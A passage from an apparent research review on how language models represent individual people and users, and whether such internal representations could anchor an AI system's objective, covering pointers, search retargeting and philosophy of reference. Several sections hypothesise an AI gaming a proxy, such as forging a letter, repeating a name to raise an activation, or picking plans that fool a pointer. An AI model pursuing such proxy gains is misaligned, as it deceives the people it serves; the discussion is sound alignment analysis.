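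The improved probe still reversed in some conversations. In one, a chatbot discussed whether it was conscious. In another, a chatbot talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Other people or models had produced these conversations, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if it had taken part. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed about the same for general science questions. After the chakra conversation, the accuracy of Gemma's answers about chakras also fell, from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95 per cent.

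In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the direction reversed repeatedly as the model took each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think the changes reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in its knowledge. They also found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. Their sample of conversations was small, and the test questions may have influenced the activations.

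They didn't test any user attributes, but the results suggest when a user probe might fail. If Joan rehearses a difficult phone call with the assistant and plays her landlord, Mr Hale, a probe for the user's gender might give his gender instead of hers. Her requests about gears and roofs seem less likely to cause this problem, because they don't give anyone a new role. The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Many studies of user attributes used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so they may underestimate how much the directions change in larger models.

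The existing evidence on users covers only short conversations, so it doesn't show whether a model's estimate of a fixed attribute, such as the user's age, would stay the same over dozens of turns on unrelated subjects. I know of no measurement of such drift for users, but *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes one for the assistant. Lu and colleagues found a direction along which a model moves away from its usual assistant persona in long conversations, particularly with vulnerable users.

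A pilot test in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examined written profiles of users rather than activations. Twelve models each kept profiles of two simulated users over eight rounds of conversation. The profiles kept by GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 grew from three facts to more than 120 inferred attributes. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed at most 5 per cent of attributes between rounds, whereas Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano removed 70 to 82 per cent and in effect wrote a new profile each time. The models had instructions to keep earlier attributes, which encouraged growth, and the test covered only two users. But a wrong guess about Joan in such a profile could outlast any change in the model's activations, because the application would insert it into later conversations.

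### After further training

Some representations of people survive at least one kind of further training. Most of the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B persisted through instruction tuning, and Gemma's direction for unknown names carried over from the base model to the chat model.

To compare two versions of a model more broadly, researchers can train a crosscoder, a kind of SAE with one shared dictionary for both. Each latent has a separate direction for each version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives a simple measure of whether a latent belongs to both:

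R = |d_base| / (|d_base| + |d_tuned|),

where |d_base| and |d_tuned| are the lengths of the two directions. If a latent for Obama had lengths of 2 and 2, R would be 0.5, which suggests that both versions use it. If the lengths were 2 and 0.1, R would be about 0.95, which suggests that it belongs only to the base model.

A value near 0 or 1 can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that a latent may seem to exist only in the chat model because the crosscoder represents the same information in the base model with a different combination of latents. It addresses this by checking whether the latent's direction in the chat model also helps reconstruct the base model's activations. A latent for Obama that seemed to vanish after fine-tuning would need a similar check before anyone concluded that the model had lost its representation of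 him.

Developers may also want to change a fact about someone without changing how the model identifies them. The editing method of Meng and colleagues does this to some extent by design, because everything the model computes before the edited matrix stays the same for the same text. An entity cell in layer 2 would respond to Obama's name exactly as before, and the later, edited layer would supply a different fact. This seems right, because Obama is still the same person after he moves house. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so it doesn't guarantee this.

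### Reading a direction and steering with it

Even if a direction stays the same, its reliability for reading an attribute may differ from its reliability for changing the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, such as true and false statements. Adding Δμ to the activations is a common way to steer. The best probe also has to consider how much the activations vary within each group. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a range of directions,

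w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ describes the variation within the groups, I is the identity matrix, and w is scaled to length 1. When λ is small, the formula favours parts of the activations that vary little within each group. As λ grows, w approaches the direction of Δμ.

An invented example with two numbers shows how the directions can differ. Suppose older users' activations average 3 units higher on the first number and 1 unit higher on the second, so Δμ = (3, 1). Within each age group, the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1. With λ = 0, the probe direction is proportional to (3/9, 1/1), or about (0.33, 1). The groups differ more on the first number, but the probe relies mainly on the second because the first is noisier. If later layers respond mainly to the first number, steering along the probe direction would be inefficient.

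Sadeghi and Becker found this kind of gap for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. To make the comparison fair, they chose steering strengths that disturbed each model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best probes correctly ranked 96 to 98 per cent of example pairs, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for Δμ. But for truthfulness, the probe directions changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as Δμ did.

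For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two steered better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was.

This affects how to interpret the steering experiments on users. The Harvard team had already noticed that their most accurate probes were not the best for controlling the model. If steering with a probe's weights barely changes the answers, the model may still use the attribute along a somewhat different direction. Researchers measuring how strongly a model's answers depend on Joan's apparent age should therefore also steer with the difference between group averages.

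The two uses also transfer differently between models. Activations in different models have different dimensions, so the researchers fitted a map M that converts model A's activations into approximate activations for model B. A steering vector δ from A becomes Mδ in B. To use A's probe w on B, they converted B's activations back with a separate map N. Since

w · (N h_B) = (Nᵀ w) · h_B,

the transferred probe is Nᵀw, where h_B is B's activation vector and Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns exchanged. They fitted both maps on neutral text without telling them anything about truthfulness or sentiment.

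The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of B's own probes. Transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of B's own, and retained less than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the researchers' preset thresholds, and imperfect maps may explain part of the loss. A third direction, for questions the model couldn't answer, showed the same tendency. The evidence for the shared geometry that Holmov and colleagues found in user vectors comes mainly from reading representations, as the probes do. It doesn't establish that one model's vector for low-income users would steer another model equally well.

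### Stability case by case

The table applies the four parts of the definition of stability to each kind of representation. "Untested" means none of the studies tried that change on that representation, and a dash means the change doesn't apply. The last column covers other models as well as retrained copies because researchers have rarely retrained the same language model.

| Representation | New wording or medium | More turns or longer text | Further training | Retraining or another model |
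|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person neurons in CLIP | Held for photographs, drawings and names | — | Untested | Held for Trump, failed for others |
| Entity cells | Held in Qwen2.5-7B, often failed outside the Qwen family | Untested | Held after instruction tuning | Failed for most entities outside the Qwen family |
| SAE latents for one famous person | Held for a landmark, untested for people | Untested | Untested | Failed for most latents in general, untested for people |
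| Latents for known and unknown names | Held across types of entity, failed for one misspelling | Untested | Held from base to chat model | Held in Gemma and Llama |
| Binding tags | Failed when the order of mention changes | Partly failed in long lists and texts | Untested | Held as a mechanism in several model families |
| Probe directions for user attributes | Held for gender on Reddit, failed for probes trained on stated cues | Partly failed when interests conflict with a stated identity | Untested | Held, with similar directions in several models |
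| User vectors | Untested | Untested | Untested | Held for the overall arrangement of users |
| Behaviour towards a named user | Untested beyond two forms of one address | Untested | Untested | Held for Askell in 22 of 24 models |

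## Whether these representations could serve as pointers to a person

If an AI system is to act on behalf of Joan Tarrant, the bicycle repairer from Hull, its designers have to specify who she is. A name or a photograph is usually enough between people, because the listener already knows what a person is and can ask if anything is unclear. An objective inside a neural network is a calculation on numbers, so it can only concern Joan if some of those numbers refer to her.

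### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described a general version of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He treats a human as an ideal reasoner with a world-model, which is a set of variables connected by cause and effect. Some variables are observations, such as the light that reaches the eye. Most are things the person infers, such as trees, cars and other people. Wentworth calls these latent variables, which are unrelated to the latents of an SAE.

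If X stands for all the variables and u(X) for how much the person values a given state of the world, the person chooses actions to maximise

E[u(X)],

where E is the average over the states the person considers possible. People can only calculate this average, yet they care about the actual value of u(X). To adapt one of Wentworth's examples, suppose that Joan's brother disappeared ten years ago. She wants him to be happy, although she may never find out whether he is. A system that maximised her estimate of his happiness could forge a cheerful letter from him. To help him instead, it would need to know which man in the world her variable "my brother" corresponds to.

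Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding what in the environment, or in another world-model, corresponds to the variables in someone's world-model, and saying what "corresponds" means. Some variables, such as ghosts, probably correspond to nothing. Others, such as trees, seem to match patterns that even an alien mind would find useful for making predictions. An AI system that adopts a person's world-model adopts its mistakes too, but a system with a different world-model may not represent the things that person cares about.

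Watching what people do can't fully solve this. Joan may care about the happiness of strangers whom her choices will never affect, so her choices can't show how much she cares. A commenter on the post argues that an AI system should learn how people would want it to handle mismatches, rather than have designers impose a correspondence from outside. The commenter's reason is that people already have experience of valuing things that turn out not to exist.

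### Attaching a goal to a concept

Wentworth later suggested a way to use a network's own concepts. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) assumes that a future AI system will have a concept of whatever its designers want it to pursue, because minds that learn about the same world tend to form similar concepts. It also assumes that the system will contain a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to achieve any goal it receives. Researchers would find both and rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search.

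The plan would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the danger that training gives a system a different goal from the one its developers intended. Choosing a good goal would still be difficult. Wentworth expects that researchers will have to write the goal in the network's internal language, because no single existing concept is likely to match it. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, describes the plan as replacing a system's goal-like components with "user values". For Joan, the goal might combine a pointer to her with a concept of what someone wants.

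In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, several readers doubted that trained systems would have a search process that works for any goal. One cited the chess program Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has many shortcuts designed for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth argued that a general search process could generate new shortcuts as it needs them. He also pointed out that people routinely take on arbitrary goals, and gave the example of a colleague who had two days to find housing for 13 people. If the doubters are right, a system with an excellent representation of Joan might have no general search process to connect it to.

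Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible AI systems that learn like brains, proposed a related plan in 2023. In such a system, one part would learn a world-model and another would assign a value to each thought. Byrnes asks readers to imagine hearing the person they most admire say that the moon is wonderful. They might then collect moon-themed trading cards or apply to become astronauts. Engineers could do something similar to an AI system by finding the activations for a concept such as "human flourishing" and giving them a very high value.

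As a simplification, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its parts:

V = Σ wᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value of part i and wᵢ is its share of the thought. Suppose that engineers chose Barack Obama instead of human flourishing, setting his value to 10 and everything else to 0. If he makes up half of each thought, then "Obama recovers from an illness", "Obama falls ill" and "a poster of Obama" are all worth 5. The system would have no reason to prefer his recovery, and it might buy a lot of posters.

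Byrnes acknowledges that it makes little sense to call the moon itself good, because the moon is neither an action nor a state of the world. He expects the thought of the moon's destruction to get a negative value anyway, because the moon is present at the start of the thought and absent at the end. The same effect might protect Obama's life, but it wouldn't cover his health or his wishes. A pointer to a person identifies whom a goal is about, but the designers still have to specify what should happen to that person, for instance that he should get what he wants.

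*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) praises Byrnes's plan for being specific, practical and relatively simple. Byrnes has become less confident in it, and in *My AGI safety research* (2025) he writes that both of his main approaches to alignment, including this one, have "severe issues" that may have no solution. His biggest concern about this plan is what happens after engineers have given the system a desire, as it keeps learning and has to extend old concepts to new situations. Wentworth still intends to retarget the search, but his latest yearly update, *The Plan* (2025), calls the question of how networks represent the structure of the world "wide open".

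### What a pointer to a person needs

Suppose that a system's objective is to do what p wants, where p is some internal component that is supposed to refer to Joan. Each way this could go wrong implies a requirement for p:

- **It must pick out the person and exclude what people associate with her.** If p also responded to Joan's landlord, Mr Hale, the system might try to satisfy him too, and he may not want to pay for the roof.
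- **It must keep referring to her as she changes.** She may move, remarry, retire or change her mind about the letter. The network may also change through further training.
- **It must work for people who aren't famous.** Almost everyone who uses an AI system is closer to Joan's situation than to Obama's.
- **An objective must be able to read it.** A pattern that only a researcher's probe can find is no use unless the system's planning depends on it.
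- **It must still refer to her when something optimises against it.** A planner looks for the option with the highest score, which may get that score because the pointer has failed.

High accuracy in ordinary tests doesn't guarantee that a pointer meets the requirement about optimisation. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 fools the pointer and gets a higher score than any honest plan. Someone who checked 100 random plans would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. A planner that compared 100,000 independent plans and chose the highest-scoring one would include at least one such plan with a probability of

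1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995,

so it would almost certainly choose a plan that fools the pointer. The planner needs no intention to cheat, because simply choosing the highest score has this effect.

### An objective that uses the Obama cell

The entity cell for Obama in Qwen2.5-7B is one of the best candidates for a pointer to a person. Suppose engineers want to use it in a system that serves him.

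Developers could reward a system in proportion to how strongly it activates a neuron that responds when Obama's name appears in a text. The system could then earn a high reward by writing his name over and over, which would do nothing for Obama himself.

A more sensible design would use the neuron to specify whom the objective is about. The experiments with the placeholder X suggest how this could work. The engineers would write "What does X want?", activate the Obama cell at X, and have the system act on the answer. The neuron would provide some of what this objective needs:

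| What the objective needs | What the Obama cell provides |
|---|---|
| The identity of X | Enough for the model to answer some factual questions about Obama |
| Facts about his life | Access to facts stored elsewhere in the network |
| His present wishes | At most, access to what texts reported before training ended |
| His body and whereabouts | No connection to where he is now |
| A way to tell him from an impostor | None, since anyone can type his name |

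The neuron's activation for a given text would stay the same if Obama changed his mind about something, or if he died. The model accepts only text, so it couldn't compare a visitor's face or voice with his, and the neuron would respond to "I am Barack Obama" whoever typed it.

A neuron could help a system learn what a person wants without containing that information, just as a postal address doesn't contain the resident's wishes but a letter sent there will usually reach them. The Obama cell leads to stored facts, which a system with internet access might be able to use to look up his office, write to it and ask what he wants. This would work because some of the facts are true only of him, such as having been the 44th president of the United States, and because his office can prove that it represents him. For Joan, the model has neither an entity cell nor stored facts that could lead to her.

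### Reasons for optimism

A person may be a much easier target than human values in general. Wentworth guesses that a network's internal language can express "user intention" more easily than "human values", and his theory of why some concepts are natural also seems to favour people as targets. *The Plan* gives the example of a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules soon destroy almost all information about their earlier positions, so even a superintelligent observer would summarise the gas by its energy, volume and number of molecules. Information that survives over time tends to be available in many places at once.

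By the same reasoning, a network that learns to predict the world should have some representation of each person who matters to its predictions. Obama has the same parents, date of birth and past in every accurate text about him. People also seldom disagree about who Obama is, though they do disagree about what counts as flourishing. One reader of *The Plan* objects that Wentworth's theory combines particular objects, such as a certain tree, with general concepts, such as "tree", so the theory might need more work to explain how a network represents individuals.

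Another advantage is that people can speak for themselves. A system with a poor description of human values might pursue them wrongly for a long time before anyone noticed. But if a system can reliably reach Joan, it can ask what she wants even if its description of her is poor, and she can tell it to stop. The pointer then needs to contain very little about her. Her wishes can also change, because the system gets them from her instead of predicting them from a stored profile.

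An AI system could also identify Joan largely by means outside its neural network. A bank can pay Joan's pension into her account without any concept of Joan, because it relies on account numbers, passwords and documents. Similarly, an AI system could define its principal as the person who registered a particular key, and use its internal representation of Joan only to understand her requests. Someone could steal the key, but people have long experience of dealing with such thefts.

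Finally, most of the representations that researchers have studied, such as the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, arose by accident, and nobody designed them to meet the requirements for a pointer. Developers could train a network to have a pointer to one person, and some researchers have already done this on a small scale.

### Tokens trained to stand for one individual

Generative models can draw a bicycle repairer, but they can't draw Joan from her name alone. *An Image Is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, which adds a new word to the vocabulary of a text-to-image model. The user supplies three to five photographs of the subject. The method trains only the new word's vector, v, and keeps all the model's weights fixed.

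The model creates pictures by removing noise step by step. In training, the method adds known noise ε to a photograph, gives the model a short description that contains the new word, and adjusts v to minimise the average of

|ε − ε̂(z, t, c(v))|²,

where z is the noisy picture, t is the amount of noise, c(v) is the description after the model has encoded it, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise. If v carries useful information about the subject, the model can estimate the noise more accurately. Afterwards, the user can put the new word in other sentences, for example to ask for an oil painting of the subject. The original experiments mostly used objects and artistic styles, and the paper acknowledges that the method can miss a subject's precise shape. This is a serious weakness for faces, since small differences in shape are a large part of what distinguishes one person from another.

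Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method, *Yo'LLaVA*, for a model that answers questions about pictures. From about five photographs, it learns a name for the subject and 16 more tokens that describe the subject. The model's existing weights again stay fixed, and a small addition lets it write the new name. Some training questions are about whether the subject appears in a picture, and many of the pictures show similar-looking people or things. Others are about the subject's appearance and come without a picture, so the model has to answer from the tokens. *Yo'Chameleon* (2025) extended the approach to a model that can answer questions about a subject and draw new pictures of it.

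These tokens meet some requirements that entity cells don't. They work for someone with no public record, and the network can use them directly, like ordinary words. Training on lookalikes also aims to distinguish the person from similar people, which the search for entity cells did not. The vectors would be of little use in a retrained model, but Joan could make new ones from the same photographs.

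Even so, a test with a few hundred lookalikes provides little evidence about whether a token picks out one person among millions. If a token rejected 99 per cent of other people, it would still accept about 600,000 people in a country of 60 million. Joan's token would probably accept any identical twin of hers, and perhaps a good photograph of Joan that someone else held up to the camera. It also represents her as she looked in five photographs, so it could fail as she ages. Above all, the tokens represent her appearance, which gives no information about what she wants.

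### High activation without the person

A system rewarded for activating a representation has an incentive to do so by the easiest means. Researchers already do this deliberately with some interpretability methods. Feature visualisation can strongly activate a person neuron in CLIP with no person in front of a camera, and a typographic attack can mislead the same model with a handwritten word.

The middle-layer decoder of Choi and colleagues had a similar weakness, because optimising against it changed the decoder's answers much more than it changed the model's behaviour. An objective based on those answers would have rewarded changes that hardly affected how the model treated the user.

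Byrnes has a good reply to the simplest version of this objection. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and train themselves to believe it was the moon, because they would judge this plan by their present values and they know the circle isn't the moon. Similarly, a system that cared about Obama and understood the world would predict that a page covered with his name wouldn't help him.

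The reply depends on what the objective evaluates. Filling the page with Obama's name is a good plan if the objective rewards the activation that a plan eventually causes, but worthless if it evaluates the system's prediction of what would happen to Obama. Training an assistant on its measured activations would create the first kind of objective, while Byrnes's design attempts the second. But even in that design, part of the network must recognise whether an imagined future is good for Obama, and a powerful planner might find futures that this part misjudges. Byrnes's trading card example shows how value can spread from the moon to things that merely involve it.

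A system's understanding of a concept can also change. Byrnes worries that as an AI system learns more, the associations that make up "human flourishing" might conflict, and the system would then have to decide which of them it cares about. The same could happen to its concept of a particular person, even without any new science. If Joan developed dementia and refused care she had earlier said she would want, a pointer to Joan wouldn't determine whether her earlier or current wishes should count. Families and courts struggle with such cases even though they have no doubt about who the person is.

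### Whether a model's words refer to anyone

Philosophers have discussed for decades what makes a name refer to one person and no other. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen apply their answers to language models. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the fact that a model has only ever received text does not show that its words can't refer to anything outside that text.

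They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could appear. In one, ants happen to trace the letters in the sand. In the other, a student called Luke sends it in a text after reading it in a very short article. Kurt Gödel proved this, not Giuseppe Peano, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false. Yet his message is clearly a false statement about Peano, whereas the ants have made no statement.

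Luke's word refers to Peano even though his information fits Gödel better, so its referent can't be whoever best fits what he believes. According to externalism, a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Deference to experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about beeches, because they use the word for whatever tree the experts call a beech.

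A language model's training texts have the same kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen think its use of "Peano" may refer to Peano too. They don't claim to have proved this. It depends on whether the model belongs to the relevant community of speakers, and perhaps on whether it can have a minimal intention to use words as others do. They also treat whether a model's words refer as a separate question from whether the model itself refers to anyone.

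Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history isn't enough to determine what it refers to. Every event in the history of "water" that involved H₂O also involved oxygen, so something else must explain why the word refers to water and not to oxygen. The same argument applies to people. Whenever someone met Obama and used his name, Obama's head was also involved, but the name refers to the whole man. Ostertag notes that Kripke himself required each speaker to intend to use a name as the person they learned it from did. Ostertag sees no barrier in principle to models' words referring if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

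Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept that the historical account has some force for names, but argue that it covers only a narrow class of words. It can't explain what "I", "here" or "them" refer to, because that depends on who is speaking, where they are and whom they mean. They also defend an older view that people, not words, refer to things, and deny that current models can form the necessary intentions. They still want readers to be able to call a model's statement about Peano true or false. One of their suggestions is to treat the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, as members of the community.

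Their point about "I" and "here" is especially relevant to chat assistants. A model's representation of its user is closer to "you" than to "Joan", since it applies to whoever is in that role. "You" refers to Joan while she is typing, but it stops referring to her when her daughter takes over the keyboard. An objective meant to benefit Joan for years therefore needs something closer to a name.

Other philosophers accept that models' words refer but explain it differently. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) defend the view that even a model's new sentences can get their meaning from the texts it learned from, much as a printed book gets its meaning from its author. They find it harder to explain cases where a model makes up a name and uses it to refer to something. They argue that, on some theories of the mind, such cases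 are evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, covers internal states as well as words, so its account is more directly relevant to neurons and latents. On this account, a state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long and indirect chain, and has a suitable history of selection. The Obama cell carries information that goes back to Obama through millions of texts. Whether it meets the second condition depends on what training selected it for. Training rewarded the prediction of words, so the cell's function might be to track Obama or only to track texts that mention him.

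A trained token has a clearer history. Kripke describes the origin of a name as a kind of baptism, in which someone attaches a word to a person who is present. Joan does something very similar when she uploads five photographs of herself and chooses a name for the token, and training then selects the vector for how well it represents her. On an externalist view, the token could refer to Joan even if it would also fit her twin.

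But this kind of reference isn't enough for an objective. A network's activations depend only on its weights and its current input. If Joan and her daughter typed the same message from the same account, the activations would be the same, apart from any random variation in the computation, so no neuron, latent or user vector would differ between them. The history that makes a name refer to one woman affects the activations only if it has left some trace in the weights or the input.

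A system whose objective is to find the best match can therefore choose a different person from the one the name refers to. If it awarded a prize to whoever best fitted Luke's information about Peano, Gödel would win. To give the prize to Peano, the system would have to trace Luke's information back through the article to its sources. For Joan, it could check who registered the account, which photographs she supplied and whether the person typing now supplied them.
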